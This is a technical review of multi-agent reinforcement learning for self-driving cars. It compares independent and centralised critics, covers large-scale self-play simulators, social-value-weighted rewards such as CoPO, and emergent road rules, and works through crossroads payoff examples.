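The training step reduces the average of (y − Q(o, a))². The target network Q⁻ is here an older copy of Q, refreshed from time to time. Suppose a car slowed down and received a reward of 1, and Q⁻ rates its four possible next manoeuvres at 2, 4, 1 and 0. With γ = 0.9, the target y is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If Q currently rates slowing down at 4, the training step raises that estimate a little. Unlike MADDPG's target, this one does not include the other cars' actions.

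The replay buffer makes training more stable. Consecutive moments of a drive are almost alike, so a network trained on them in order would keep shifting to fit whatever happened in the last few seconds. Random samples from a large buffer mix many situations. DQN also needs less driving data because it can use each record in many updates.

However, a replay buffer is designed for an environment whose rules stay the same. Suppose DQN drives car A at the crossroads from the payoff table. Three quarters of the records in its buffer were collected when B went 10% of the time, and the rest were collected recently, with B going 30% of the time. Going is now worth 3 − 13 × 0.3 = −0.9 to A and waiting is worth 0.3, so A should wait. But B went in only 15% of the stored records, so A estimates that going is worth 1.05 and waiting 0.15. A keeps pulling out until newer records have replaced enough of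 the old ones, and by then B may have changed again. A smaller buffer lags less, but its samples are less varied.

Memory doesn't solve this problem. Amato describes DRQN, a variant of DQN in which a recurrent layer summarises what the agent has observed so far, and the program samples stretches of history instead of single steps. A car with such a memory might learn to recognise a pushy driver from the past few seconds, but its training data would still come from drivers whose behaviour has since changed.

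DQN also has its own problem at the crossroads, because it always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Two cars that run the same network and have identical observations will therefore both go or both wait, and they can't follow the mixed strategy in which each goes 21% of the time.

### PPO, which learns and then discards

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a critic and a policy that outputs a probability for each action. All the cars drive with the current policy for a short stretch, then the program updates both networks on the data from that stretch and discards the data. In the Apple driving study *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used stretches of 128 steps, or about 38 seconds of driving, and trained on each batch three times. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues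 (2026) also discarded their data after every policy update.

The independent version of the critic estimates one number, V(o), for the return a car can expect from its present observation. The surprise at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

and the *advantage* of the action at that step adds up this surprise and the later ones, with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set γ to 0.999 and λ to 0.95. With steps of 0.3 seconds, a surprise four seconds after the action therefore counts about half as much as one immediately after it.

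A positive advantage calls for making the action more likely, and PPO limits how far one update can go. Let ρ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where clip holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. (The width of 0.2 is a setting, and the one Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used.) Take the crossroads early in training, when each car goes 10% of the time. The situation is worth 0.1 × 1.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.26 to A. If A goes and B waits, A gets 3, an advantage of 2.74. Raising A's probability of going from 10% to 12% increases the objective from 2.74 to 3.29. Raising it to 15% adds nothing, because the clip holds the value at 3.29. The limit doesn't protect mistakes. If going led to a crash and the new policy makes going more likely, the formula applies the full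 penalty without clipping.

PPO's small steps and fresh data suit a road where every car is learning, because the same limit applies to B. If B's probability of going rises from 10% to 12% in one update, the value of going falls from 1.7 to 1.44 for A, and A's next batch already reflects the change. An update can exceed the clip, because one set of weights serves many situations and can shift a probability further than any single sample rewards. B's behaviour can also still drift a long way, since its probability of going, rising by a fifth per update, gets from 10% to 50% in nine updates. But the critic can follow that change step by step, while a replay buffer would still be full of data from B's old policy.

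PPO does not remove the noise that a centralised critic is meant to reduce. When B goes 10% of the time, the advantage of going is 2.74 in nine cases out of ten and −10.26 in the other. The average of 1.44 is correct, but individual samples have a standard deviation of 3.9. The typical error of the average is 0.39 with 100 crossings and 0.04 with 10,000. A large enough batch therefore provides much of the noise reduction of a better-informed critic, but it requires a lot more driving.

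PPO's main drawback is that it needs many simulated steps, because it uses each one a few times and then discards it. The two independent learners therefore fail under different conditions, DQN when the other cars' behaviour changes quickly and PPO when simulation is slow, so a poor result for one is weak evidence about the other. For instance, Lowe and colleagues compared MADDPG with DDPG and DQN on the speaker-and-listener task, but both of those methods learn from replay buffers, so the comparison tells us little about PPO.

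### What a car's own view covers

Supporters of independent learning can argue that a car knows most of what it needs even without knowing its neighbours' plans. In Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' work, each car observes the position, heading, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres, along with lanes, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights. It doesn't observe other road users' goals, acceleration or driving style.

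Training results suggest that a critic can often predict the outcome from the car's own view alone. The program skipped every step whose advantage was smaller than 1% of the typical maximum, which removed about 80% of all steps. On those steps, a critic with only the car's own view had predicted the outcome closely. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues explain that ordinary traffic, such as orderly driving between intersections, dominates the data as training progresses. The result is consistent with Iqbal and Sha's treasure task, where independent learners also did well. But the local critic was noticeably wrong on the remaining fifth of steps, which probably occur in places such as contested junctions.

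The local critic also learned which vehicles matter. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed road users one at a time from recorded scenes and measured how much the critic's estimate changed. The estimate responded to a speeding car approaching a queue at a red light, even when the critic's own car could do nothing about it. MAAC similarly learns how much weight to give the other cars' observations and actions, but this critic used only one car's view.

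These simulations deliberately hide some information about each car from the others. Each car draws its own reward weights at the start of an episode, so some put avoiding collisions above almost everything else and others may run red lights. Up to 5% of the cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that a policy has to become robust to cope with this hidden variation.

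A local critic also avoids MADDPG's problem of an input that grows with the number of cars. With 150 cars, a MADDPG critic would take in 150 observations of up to 20 neighbours each, or up to 3,000 entries for at most 150 vehicles. This argument is much weaker against MADDPG's successors, such as Yan and colleagues' critic, which lists each vehicle once.

One shared network learns from every car's experience and speeds up simulation, because one pass through the network chooses all the cars' actions at once. Random reward weights reduce the problem of identical cars making identical choices, since two cars in the same position can now behave differently. The weights don't settle which car goes first, because each car observes only its own weights and must still treat the other's choice as random.

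### Independent PPO in StarCraft

The idea that independent PPO might be enough gained support outside driving. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested independent PPO on StarCraft battles in which each learning agent controls one unit of a team. It matched or beat leading methods that trained with joint information, and needed little tuning. The researchers suspected that it copes well with some kinds of non-stationarity. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, ran PPO with and without a centralised critic, and the two versions performed about equally well on most of the StarCraft maps.

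The benchmark was a weak test of whether more information helps. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023) showed in *SMACv2* that on many of the original maps a policy could win a fair share of battles knowing only how much time had passed, so observing more could make little difference there. They built a new version with random starting positions and unit types. In both versions the units share one reward, so they have no reason to compete with each other as cars might for a gap in traffic.

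### Self-play at scale

The case for independent learners in driving rests on *self-play*, which means training a policy in traffic driven by copies of itself. Early attempts were slow. In 2022, PPO agents in the Nocturne simulator took about two days on one graphics processor (GPU), at 2,000 steps a second, to reach their goals 80% of the time.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, moved to GPUDrive, a simulator that runs many scenes in parallel on a GPU. One policy drove up to 64 cars in each nine-second scene, taken from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset of recorded traffic. Each car had to reach the place where its human driver had ended up. It earned 1 for arriving and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The policy could see 50 metres and had no memory, and its network had only about 50,000 weights.

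Training for two billion steps took a day on a single A100 GPU. In 10,000 scenes that the policy had not trained on, 99.8% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. These figures slightly overstate how well the policy drives, because many cars start next to their goals. Without those cars, 99.4% reached their goals, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that the cars crash about once every 30 minutes of driving, far more often than human drivers do.

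Almost 9% of the test scenes contained a failure, and collisions were more common on some types of road than others. The worst scenes included intersections, fast highways and crowded places where one car has to yield to another or make room for it. Supporters of centralised critics would predict failures there, but these scenes are also hard for other reasons, such as tight time limits and rare road layouts.

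Cusumano-Towner and colleagues went much further with Gigaflow, their own simulator. It ran 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users, on randomly stretched and mirrored versions of eight maps. A full training run covered a trillion steps and 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on eight A100 GPUs. During training, they tested the policy on a highway where an obstruction forces several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After five billion, they could merge, but cars in the leftmost lane usually failed. After 100 billion, every car got through in all 100 trials. A merge from three directions without traffic lights took the full trillion steps to become reliable.

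Independent learners can therefore learn to merge, but they need an enormous amount of experience. Nakka and colleagues trained MADDPG to merge two streams of cars in only 15,000 episodes. The comparison is uneven because their cars exchanged data by radio and drove on only one kind of road, but supporters of centralised critics might still hope to reduce the experience needed for training.

The Gigaflow policy beat the previous best results on three benchmarks without training on them. On nuPlan, which is built from recorded city driving, it scored 93.8 out of 100, against 92.2 for the best rival. In 44,097 scenes in the Waymax simulator, it collided in 0.43%, compared with 4.59% for a policy that imitated human drivers and 6.50% for DQN. The gap with DQN can't be attributed to PPO alone, because the DQN agent trained on the benchmark's data and at a much smaller scale.

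Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' best-known result is an average of more than three million kilometres between incidents. It comes from a special test with 50 cars per world, all running copies of one policy with reward weights set for safety. The cars made 15 decisions a second, and the test left out the noise in how cars respond to their controls. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the drivers around them are not copies of themselves. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), even the best pure self-play policies collided in 8.7% of scenes when driving among recorded human drivers, who don't react to the trained car.

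Since then, training has become much faster. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that trains cars at about 300,000 steps a second on one GPU. It reproduces GPUDrive's results on 10,000 Waymo scenes in about 15 minutes, compared with a day for GPUDrive. The experiments in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) ran 1.5 billion steps of PufferDrive, with 32 cars per scene, in about nine hours on a T4, a small, old GPU.

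Gigaflow's results haven't been easy to repeat, even though simulation steps take little compute. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar method in PufferDrive on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy the policy. They trained two networks, each about a tenth of Gigaflow's size, for eight to ten days on one B200 GPU. The networks trained on 630 and 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. On the CARLA simulator's test routes, they scored 30 and 29 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93. In Waymax, they collided in 4.3% and 2.2% of scenes.

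Much of the shortfall had little to do with other cars. The policies had no reward for obeying stop signs and ignored them. Some drove round red lights through the oncoming lane, where crossing carried no penalty. In CARLA, the better network's collisions with vehicles and pedestrians were broadly in line with Gigaflow's. Sisask and colleagues also set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. The cars had learned to take turns, and none of the encounters ended in a crash. But they had not learned who had priority by law, and the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases even though the stop line was on the side road.

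### From exact positions to camera images

All of these cars receive exact positions and speeds as numbers. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, extended self-play to a policy that works from images. Training such a large network by reinforcement learning alone takes too much experience, so they first trained a small teacher on numerical observations for 25 billion steps, using 335,000 twenty-second scenes. An image-based student then drove every car for 150 million steps, learning from the path the teacher would have taken from each position. They then adapted the student's vision to real camera images.

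On HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes photographically, the resulting network scored 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 when the same network learned by imitating human drivers. On a second benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, it scored 50.1 against 48.3, though a version of the human-imitating network with additional training data reached 54.7. Self-play, in which a network trains against copies of itself, also worked better than training a single car. The simpler of the two networks scored 33.2 on HUGSIM with self-play and 30.1 without it.

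This design complicates the argument for learning from a car's own view. The student had only pictures, but in training it learned from a teacher that had exact positions. In a test with a small network, the student needed roughly 3,000 times fewer steps to reach a given score than reinforcement learning from images. The privileged information therefore helped a great deal, but it concerned the car's own surroundings and came through a teacher instead of a critic. *SPACeR* (2025) brings in shared information through the reward, using a signal from a large centralised model of human traffic to reward self-play cars for human-like driving.

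### What the critics received

The runs support independent learning only if their critics were local. The table lists what each critic received and what each study varied in its main comparisons.

| Study | Critic's input in training | What the comparisons varied |
|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues, GPUDrive | the car's own 50-metre view, through layers shared with the policy | number of training scenes |
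| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, Gigaflow | the car's own view, in a separate network of nearly the same design | skipping of uninformative steps, noise, random rewards and vehicle dynamics |
| Sisask and colleagues, PufferDrive | the car's own view, in one network with two outputs | type of network |
| Koprulu and colleagues, GPUDrive | the car's own observation | choice of scenes to train on |
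| Rowe and colleagues, teacher | the teacher follows Gigaflow's design and trains with decentralised PPO | self-play, single-car training and imitation |

The successes count as independent learning for this comparison because no car's critic had access to another car's goal or observation, even though all the cars shared a network.

None of these comparisons replaces the local critic with a centralised one. They show that a local critic is enough to reach a certain standard of driving at a certain scale, but not whether a centralised critic would have done better or reached the same standard with a tenth of the driving. Other changes have produced savings of that order. Koprulu and colleagues trained the policy on scenes that it solved only some of the time, or that otherwise seemed likely to improve it. They reached a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier than with random scenes and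 cut training time by 77%.

To save memory, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues stored the full state of each world and rebuilt every car's observation from it when needed. A centralised critic could have used the same records, although processing them for over a million steps a second would have slowed training. Simulators can now get through 10,000 Waymo scenes in 15 minutes, so the missing control experiment would no longer take much compute. It would mean training the same policy twice, changing only the critic's input, and counting how many steps each version needs.

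## The case that conflicting aims matter more than missing information

On a third view, the main difficulty at a busy junction is that the cars' rewards conflict, and even a much better-informed critic would not remove it. Zhang and colleagues argue in their survey that purely egoistic independent learning may fail when agents' interests conflict, so training should take social preferences into account.

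Better information may not help when cars have conflicting aims. Suppose four cars reach a crowded junction from four roads, and each can either wait until its exit is clear or push in. Pushing in earns a car 2 points but takes 1 point from each of the other three by blocking them. Whatever the others do, a car scores 2 points more by pushing in. If all four push in, each ends up with 2 − 3 = −1, though each would have had 0 if all had waited. A centralised critic that receives every car's position, destination and action will correctly estimate that pushing in is worth 2 points more, and the policy will learn to push in.

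If each car instead receives the average of the four rewards, a car that pushes in changes the total by 2 − 3 = −1 and lowers its own reward by a quarter of a point. The cars then learn to hold back.

A situation in which self-interest works against the group in this way is called a *social dilemma*. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) describes driving as a series of social dilemmas. If drivers cared only about their own progress, nobody would slow down to let an oncoming car turn across their path, yet people often do.

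Such dilemmas may be less common than the theory suggests. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) examined recorded lane changes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and found that about 4% of the situations were social dilemmas for the active vehicle and 11% for the passive one. Most were prisoner's dilemmas, like the four-car example, or stag hunts, in which both drivers do best by cooperating but neither wants to be the only one who does. Chicken, the game most similar to the crossroads game, was rare. Junctions without signals probably produce more conflict than lane changes do, but the figures suggest that only a small part of ordinary driving depends on how drivers resolve such conflicts.

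### Social value orientation

*Social value orientation* (SVO) is a measure from psychology of how a person weighs other people's outcomes against their own. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a test with six questions, each offering a range of ways to divide money with a stranger. In one of them, participants choose an amount between 50 and 100 for themselves, and the stranger gets 150 minus that amount. The score is an angle:

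SVO = arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50))

Someone who keeps 80 on average and gives 75 scores arctan(25/30), or about 40 degrees. Angles between roughly 22 and 57 degrees are classed as prosocial, those between −12 and 22 as individualistic, and those above 57 as altruistic. People who score below −12 are classed as competitive, which means they will give up money to stay further ahead of the other person.

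Murphy and colleagues gave this test and two older ones to 56 people. Averaged over the tests, about 59% were prosocial and 35% individualistic. Of the 46 who took the new test twice, a week apart, 89% stayed in the same category. Among 100 other people who played a single prisoner's dilemma for money, the angle predicted cooperation only weakly, with a correlation of 0.24.

Schwarting and colleagues used the angle, φ, to define what a driver tries to maximise:

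utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × the other driver's reward

At 0 degrees only the driver's own reward counts, at 45 degrees both count equally, and at 90 degrees only the other driver's counts. At −45 degrees the driver maximises its own reward minus the other driver's.

### Four temperaments at the crossroads

In the crossroads game from the payoff table, suppose A and B share one policy and have identical observations, so both go with the same probability p. If each car is trained only on its own reward, training takes them to the equilibrium in which both randomise, at p = 3/14. It settles there because going has a higher expected reward than waiting when p is below 3/14 and a lower one when p is above it. At this equilibrium they crash about 4.6% of the time.

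If each car receives the pair's average reward, both get 2 when one goes and the other waits. Going is worth −10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 12p and waiting is worth 2p, so the cars settle at p = 1/7 and crash about 2% of the time. An angle of 45 degrees gives the same result, because it also weighs both rewards equally.

| Angle φ | Each car goes | Crash | One car gets through | Both wait | Average reward per car |
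|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45° (competitive) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | −10 |
| 0° (individualistic) | 21.4% | 4.6% | 33.7% | 61.7% | 0.21 |
| 45° (prosocial) | 14.3% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 73.5% | 0.29 |
| 90° (altruistic) | 7.1% | 0.5% | 13.3% | 86.2% | 0.21 |

Sharing the reward removes the conflict, since neither car now gains by going first itself. But it doesn't determine which car should go, so the prosocial pair still earns far less than the 2 points each that taking turns would bring. Most of its gain over the individualistic pair comes from crashing less, and it gets a car through the junction less often. Two altruists earn no more than two individualists because each keeps waiting for the other. Competitive cars always go, since a crash lowers both rewards equally and so neither car does worse than the other.

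A penalty for waiting reduces the standoffs but increases crashes. *CoopDistill* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, includes an ongoing penalty for waiting in its team reward. Suppose each car at the crossroads lost 1 point whenever both waited. Cars rewarded with the pair's average would then each go 20% of the time. They would both wait 64% of the time instead of 73.5%, but their crash rate would double to 4%.

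These probabilities depend on the rewards and on what the policy observes, so a critic that held all four entries of the payoff table would not change them. Cars with separate policies or different observations could still learn that one goes and the other waits.

### How CoPO sets the mixture

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, built this kind of mixture into a training method called CoPO. They wanted to simulate traffic in which each driver pursues their own goal and may cooperate with a neighbour at one moment and compete at the next. They used five scenes in the MetaDrive simulator, including a roundabout, a tollgate and an unprotected intersection, which started with 10 to 40 cars. Each car earns reward for progress towards its destination, and a final bonus or penalty depending on how its trip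 ends.

CoPO first computes a *neighbourhood reward* for each car i at every step. This is the average reward of the cars within 10 metres:

rᴺᵢ = (sum of rⱼ over all cars j within 10 metres of car i) / (number of those cars)

It then mixes this with the car's own reward:

rᶜᵢ = cos(φ) × rᵢ + sin(φ) × rᴺᵢ

Peng and colleagues call φ the local coordination factor and let it range from −90 to 90 degrees. The neighbourhood average covers every car within 10 metres, which in the formula as written includes the car itself, so a car still counts its own reward even at 90 degrees. For two cars alone at a crossroads, 90 degrees in CoPO gives each car the pair's average reward, which is 45 degrees on the psychologists' scale.

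Including the car itself in the neighbourhood average makes yielding less attractive. Suppose a car can push in and earn 0.8 while two neighbours stand still and earn nothing, or yield and earn nothing while each neighbour earns 0.8. The neighbourhood average is 0.27 if the car pushes in and 0.53 if it yields. On this step alone, yielding is the better choice only if φ is above about 72 degrees. If the average covered only the two neighbours, the threshold would be 45 degrees.

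In training, CoPO mixes advantages instead of rewards. One value network estimates the return from the car's own rewards, and a second estimates the return from the neighbourhood reward. CoPO uses each estimate to compute an advantage for the action the car took. It then adds the two advantages, using the same cosine and sine weights, and puts the sum into PPO's clipped objective, so the same two networks can serve cars with different values of φ. Each car draws its φ from a normal distribution when it enters the scene. The distribution starts with a mean of zero and a narrow spread, so the cars begin almost purely selfish.

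An outer loop then adjusts the bell curve for the whole population. After each round of policy updates, the program works out how a slightly larger φ would have changed them. The mixed advantage would have changed in proportion to

−sin(φ) × own advantage + cos(φ) × neighbourhood advantage

At φ = 0, the derivative of the mixed advantage with respect to φ is the neighbourhood advantage, so a larger φ would have pushed the policy further towards actions that benefit nearby cars. A third value network estimates the return from the average reward of all the cars in the scene, which gives the direction the policy should move to help them all. The program raises φ if the two directions agree and lowers it if they oppose each other. In Peng and colleagues' runs, the mean of φ tended to rise gradually and its spread narrowed.

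The whole population's reward therefore affects only the mixture. When Peng and colleagues trained the policy directly on the average reward of all cars, the policy failed to learn, probably because one car's action has little visible effect on an average over dozens of cars.

CoPO's policy and three value networks receive only the car's own local observation, and data from other cars enter training only through the reward. Peng and colleagues describe CoPO as centralised training with decentralised execution, and the program does pool rewards during training. But its critics are as local as those of independent PPO, and versions with centralised critics trained less stably.

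CoPO had the highest success rate in all five scenes, ahead of independent PPO and a version with a mean-field critic. The difference was easiest to see at the intersection, where cars trained by the other methods rushed into the centre and blocked it, while CoPO's cars yielded, queued and sometimes reversed to make room for others. CoPO's cars also cut in at times, as human drivers do.

### One critic for the driver and one for the traffic

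Another approach gives the two aims separate critics. Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, trained one policy for cars merging from two roads into one. A local critic estimates each car's return from its own reward for getting through the merge without a collision. A centralised critic receives full information about all the cars and estimates their joint reward, which includes penalties for forcing another car to brake hard and for sudden braking near the merge point. The policy update weights the local critic's signal at 0.7 and the centralised critic's at 0.3.

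Training has two stages. In the first, a single learning car drives for 20,000 episodes among robot cars that follow the right of way rigidly and never let anyone merge in front of them. This stage uses only the local critic, and the car learns to obey the rules. In the second, eight cars with copies of this policy drive together for 50,000 episodes, and training uses the centralised critic as well as the local one. Each car also has a "driver type" between −2 (less cooperative) and 2 (very cooperative), which sets its reward for finishing and which the other cars can't see.

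Hu and colleagues tested the policies in 100 random merges, using each to drive one car among others that ran the finished policy. The finished policy succeeded in every merge, while the policy from the first stage alone succeeded in 93%. The first-stage policy always yielded to the main road and held up the traffic behind it. In merges without any penalties, cars averaged 17.5 m/s with the finished policy and 13.8 m/s with the first-stage one.

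This comparison can't separate the effects of the joint reward and the centralised critic, because the second stage added both, along with more training and livelier traffic. The two critics weren't enough by themselves either, since a policy trained with both critics from the start, for the same total number of episodes, succeeded only 77% of the time.

In *COIN*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar pair of critics for cars that control their own steering and throttle. The centralised critic predicts the average reward of all cars, and the program subtracts a baseline, as MAAC does, to credit each car only with its own contribution. Zhang and colleagues argue that training only on individual rewards makes cars selfish, and that training only on the global reward produces "lazy agents" that benefit from what others do.

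COIN did best in the tests, but the results count against the idea that independent learners need a social reward. The tests included a rerun of CoPO and independent learners trained with TD3, a successor to DDPG that uses a replay buffer. The independent TD3 cars reached their destinations more often than CoPO's cars at the roundabout and the bottleneck, and only slightly less often at the intersection.

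### Road rules that emerge in training

Cars with a shared aim still need a way to decide who goes first, and a convention can provide one. *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) examines whether cars develop conventions without being given any. The cars shared one policy, trained with PPO to maximise the sum of all their returns. A centralised critic received the average of every car's encoded observations. Each car got a reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, with small penalties for jerky driving and distance from its goal. Both cars in a collision received the same penalty, regardless of fault.

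The cars received the state of a traffic light as a number with no fixed meaning, and the reward had no term for obeying it. They still learned to go on some values and stop on others, and the researchers worked out afterwards which value served as red. With enough cars on the road, they also began to keep to one side. At a real intersection from the nuScenes driving dataset, cars gave way to those that had arrived before them about 85% of the time.

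More cars and noisier sensors both encouraged these rules. A lone car had no reason to obey the light. Cars with good sensors could sometimes cross safely on red, while cars that randomly lost part of their view relied more on the signal. But too much noise hurt training, and the policy converged poorly when three quarters of the sensor readings were missing.

The traffic light solves the problem that the shared reward leaves open at the crossroads. It gives both cars one signal to act on, and as the earlier calculation showed, even selfish cars then have no reason to disobey. Pal and colleagues varied noise and density but didn't train a selfish population for comparison, so their experiment doesn't show that the summed objective was necessary. (Peng and colleagues cite the result as the work of a simple independent learner, which overlooks the centralised critic.)

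Automated cars may be able to cooperate without a common objective. The cars that Sisask and colleagues trained in Tartu had only their own rewards and local critics, yet they took turns at junctions without crashing. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) examines whether self-interested automated cars can come to cooperate in this way. It notes that mixed traffic can have several equilibria, some of which arise from rational decisions by self-interested drivers, as at the crossroads.

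### Drivers who don't share a reward

One objection to all these methods is that people on real roads don't share a reward. A driver who is late for work gains nothing when a stranger arrives early. A car trained with a shared reward for everyone's progress may wait for other drivers to yield when they won't, and drivers who discover that it always yields may take advantage of it.

One reply is that real drivers are not purely selfish. Schwarting and colleagues cite surveys in which about half of people are prosocial and 40% individualistic, and they looked for the same variation in traffic. They predicted where drivers would go in 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. A model in which drivers respond to one another but care only about themselves had about 5% less error than a model without interaction. Estimating each driver's angle from their movements, and updating it as they drove, reduced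 the error by 25%.

Merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, and the estimated angles also changed within seconds. In one merge, a driver first refused to open a gap, dropped back about three seconds later, and moved closer again once the other car had merged. An angle that changes this quickly describes a driver's behaviour in one manoeuvre better than their character, so it gives only limited support to a reward with a fixed mixture.

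*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead argues that human altruism varies too widely to rely on, so automated cars should be altruistic and guide traffic towards better outcomes for everyone. On this view, the social reward is a choice about how automated cars should behave and doesn't have to describe human drivers.

Taking other drivers' delays into account need not make the automated cars' own trips longer. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) simulated route choice on the road networks of Ingolstadt and Provins. When automated cars minimised only their own travel time, human drivers' trips became longer, whatever the share of automated cars. When each automated car also counted the delay it caused to others, with a weight of 0.1, human drivers' trips were shorter than under selfish routing,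 and the automated cars' own trips were slightly shorter too. Too large a weight could backfire. Choosing a route is slower and less dangerous than entering a junction, but the crossroads game has the same pattern. Some concern for the other driver helps both cars, while complete altruism leaves them no better off than selfishness.

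## Does the critic's extra knowledge reach the driving policy?

A centralised critic is used only in training, so its extra information can help on the road only if it has already changed the policy. The policy gets nothing from the critic except a training signal, a number that makes an action more or less likely. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) compares this signal for a centralised critic and a local one. It proves that once both critics are fully trained, the two signals are equal on average and the centralised critic's signal is at least as noisy. Earlier work had mostly assumed that a centralised critic would steady the training and help agents cooperate.

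### Two critics at the crossroads

The crossroads from the payoff table shows both results. Suppose each car goes half the time, and A's policy has a single adjustable number, θ, which a logistic function turns into the probability of going:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0, p is one half. After each crossing, the program computes

signal = slope of log π(action) with respect to θ × critic's score for the action

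and moves θ a little in the direction of the signal. The slope is 1 − p if A went and −p if A waited, so here it is +0.5 or −0.5.

A fully trained local critic scores going at −3.5 and waiting at 0.5 whatever B did, while a centralised critic scores the combination of actions that occurred.

| A | B | Slope | Local critic's score | Signal | Centralised critic's score | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
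| goes | goes | +0.5 | −3.5 | −1.75 | −10 | −5 |
| goes | waits | +0.5 | −3.5 | −1.75 | 3 | 1.5 |
| waits | goes | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1 | −0.5 |
| waits | waits | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the average signal is −1 with either critic, and A learns to go less often. The signal's variance, called the *policy-gradient variance*, is 0.56 with the local critic and 5.88 with the centralised one, so A needs about ten times as many crossings with the centralised critic to estimate the average equally well. When A goes and B waits, the centralised critic's signal pushes A towards going, which is a bad choice against a driver like B.

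### Why the averages agree

The proof follows the same steps. Let hᵢ be the history of car i, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, and let h be the histories of all the cars. A fully trained local critic's value is the average of the centralised critic's values over everything the other cars might have seen and done:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ]

The slope depends only on the car's own history and action, so it makes no difference to the average signal whether the program multiplies by the slope before or after averaging over the other cars. It does make a difference to the variance. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive the gap, which for a single adjustable number, and leaving out a constant factor, is

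Var(centralised) − Var(local) = E[Var(Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ) × slope²]

This can't be negative. At the crossroads, the variance of the centralised critic's score is 42.25 when A goes and 0.25 when A waits. The average is 21.25, and multiplying it by 0.5² gives 5.31, the difference between 5.88 and 0.56 before rounding.

The theorems assume that both critics have converged to the true values of the current policies. Lyu and colleagues call this unrealistic, since the policies keep changing while the critics learn. The theorems also require both methods to use the same form of policy and data from the current policies. The 2021 proof also cuts every history to a fixed length so that the frequencies of different histories become stable. The later version keeps whole histories and weights them by how often and how early they occur.

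Finally, all the agents share one reward, but cars with separate missions do not. The averaging step doesn't need a shared reward, only that a car's local critic and its centralised critic estimate the same return, and the crossroads calculation used A's own payoffs throughout. So the equality also holds for a car with its own reward and its own centralised critic. Agents with a shared reward all improve the same score, and under suitable conditions they reach a point where no small change in a policy would raise it. This guarantee about where training ends doesn't extend to cars with separate rewards, because each improves its own score, which shifts whenever another car changes its policy.

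The equality also fails if the centralised critic estimates a different reward, as in Hu and colleagues' merging experiments, where it estimated the joint reward of all the cars. The critic then changes what the policy is trained to maximise, as well as the information used to train it.

### Where the uncertainty goes

A's payoffs over the four combinations have a variance of 25.25. The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

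Var(payoff) = Var(average payoff of each action) + average of Var(payoff, given the action)

25.25 = 4 + 21.25

The 4 reflects the difference between going and waiting, which is what A needs to learn. The 21.25 comes from B.

A local critic has to average over B's actions while it is learning. After 100 crossings in which A went, its estimate for going is still typically off by 0.65, but once it has learned the average, it gives the policy a steady −3.5. In this game, a centralised critic's target for each combination of actions never varies, because that combination always gives the same reward. The variance of 21.25 from B's action reappears when the program updates the policy, since B's action determines which of the four values goes into the update. Sharing information therefore moves this variance from the critic's learning targets to the policy's updates, where the policy has to do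 the averaging that a local critic would have done.

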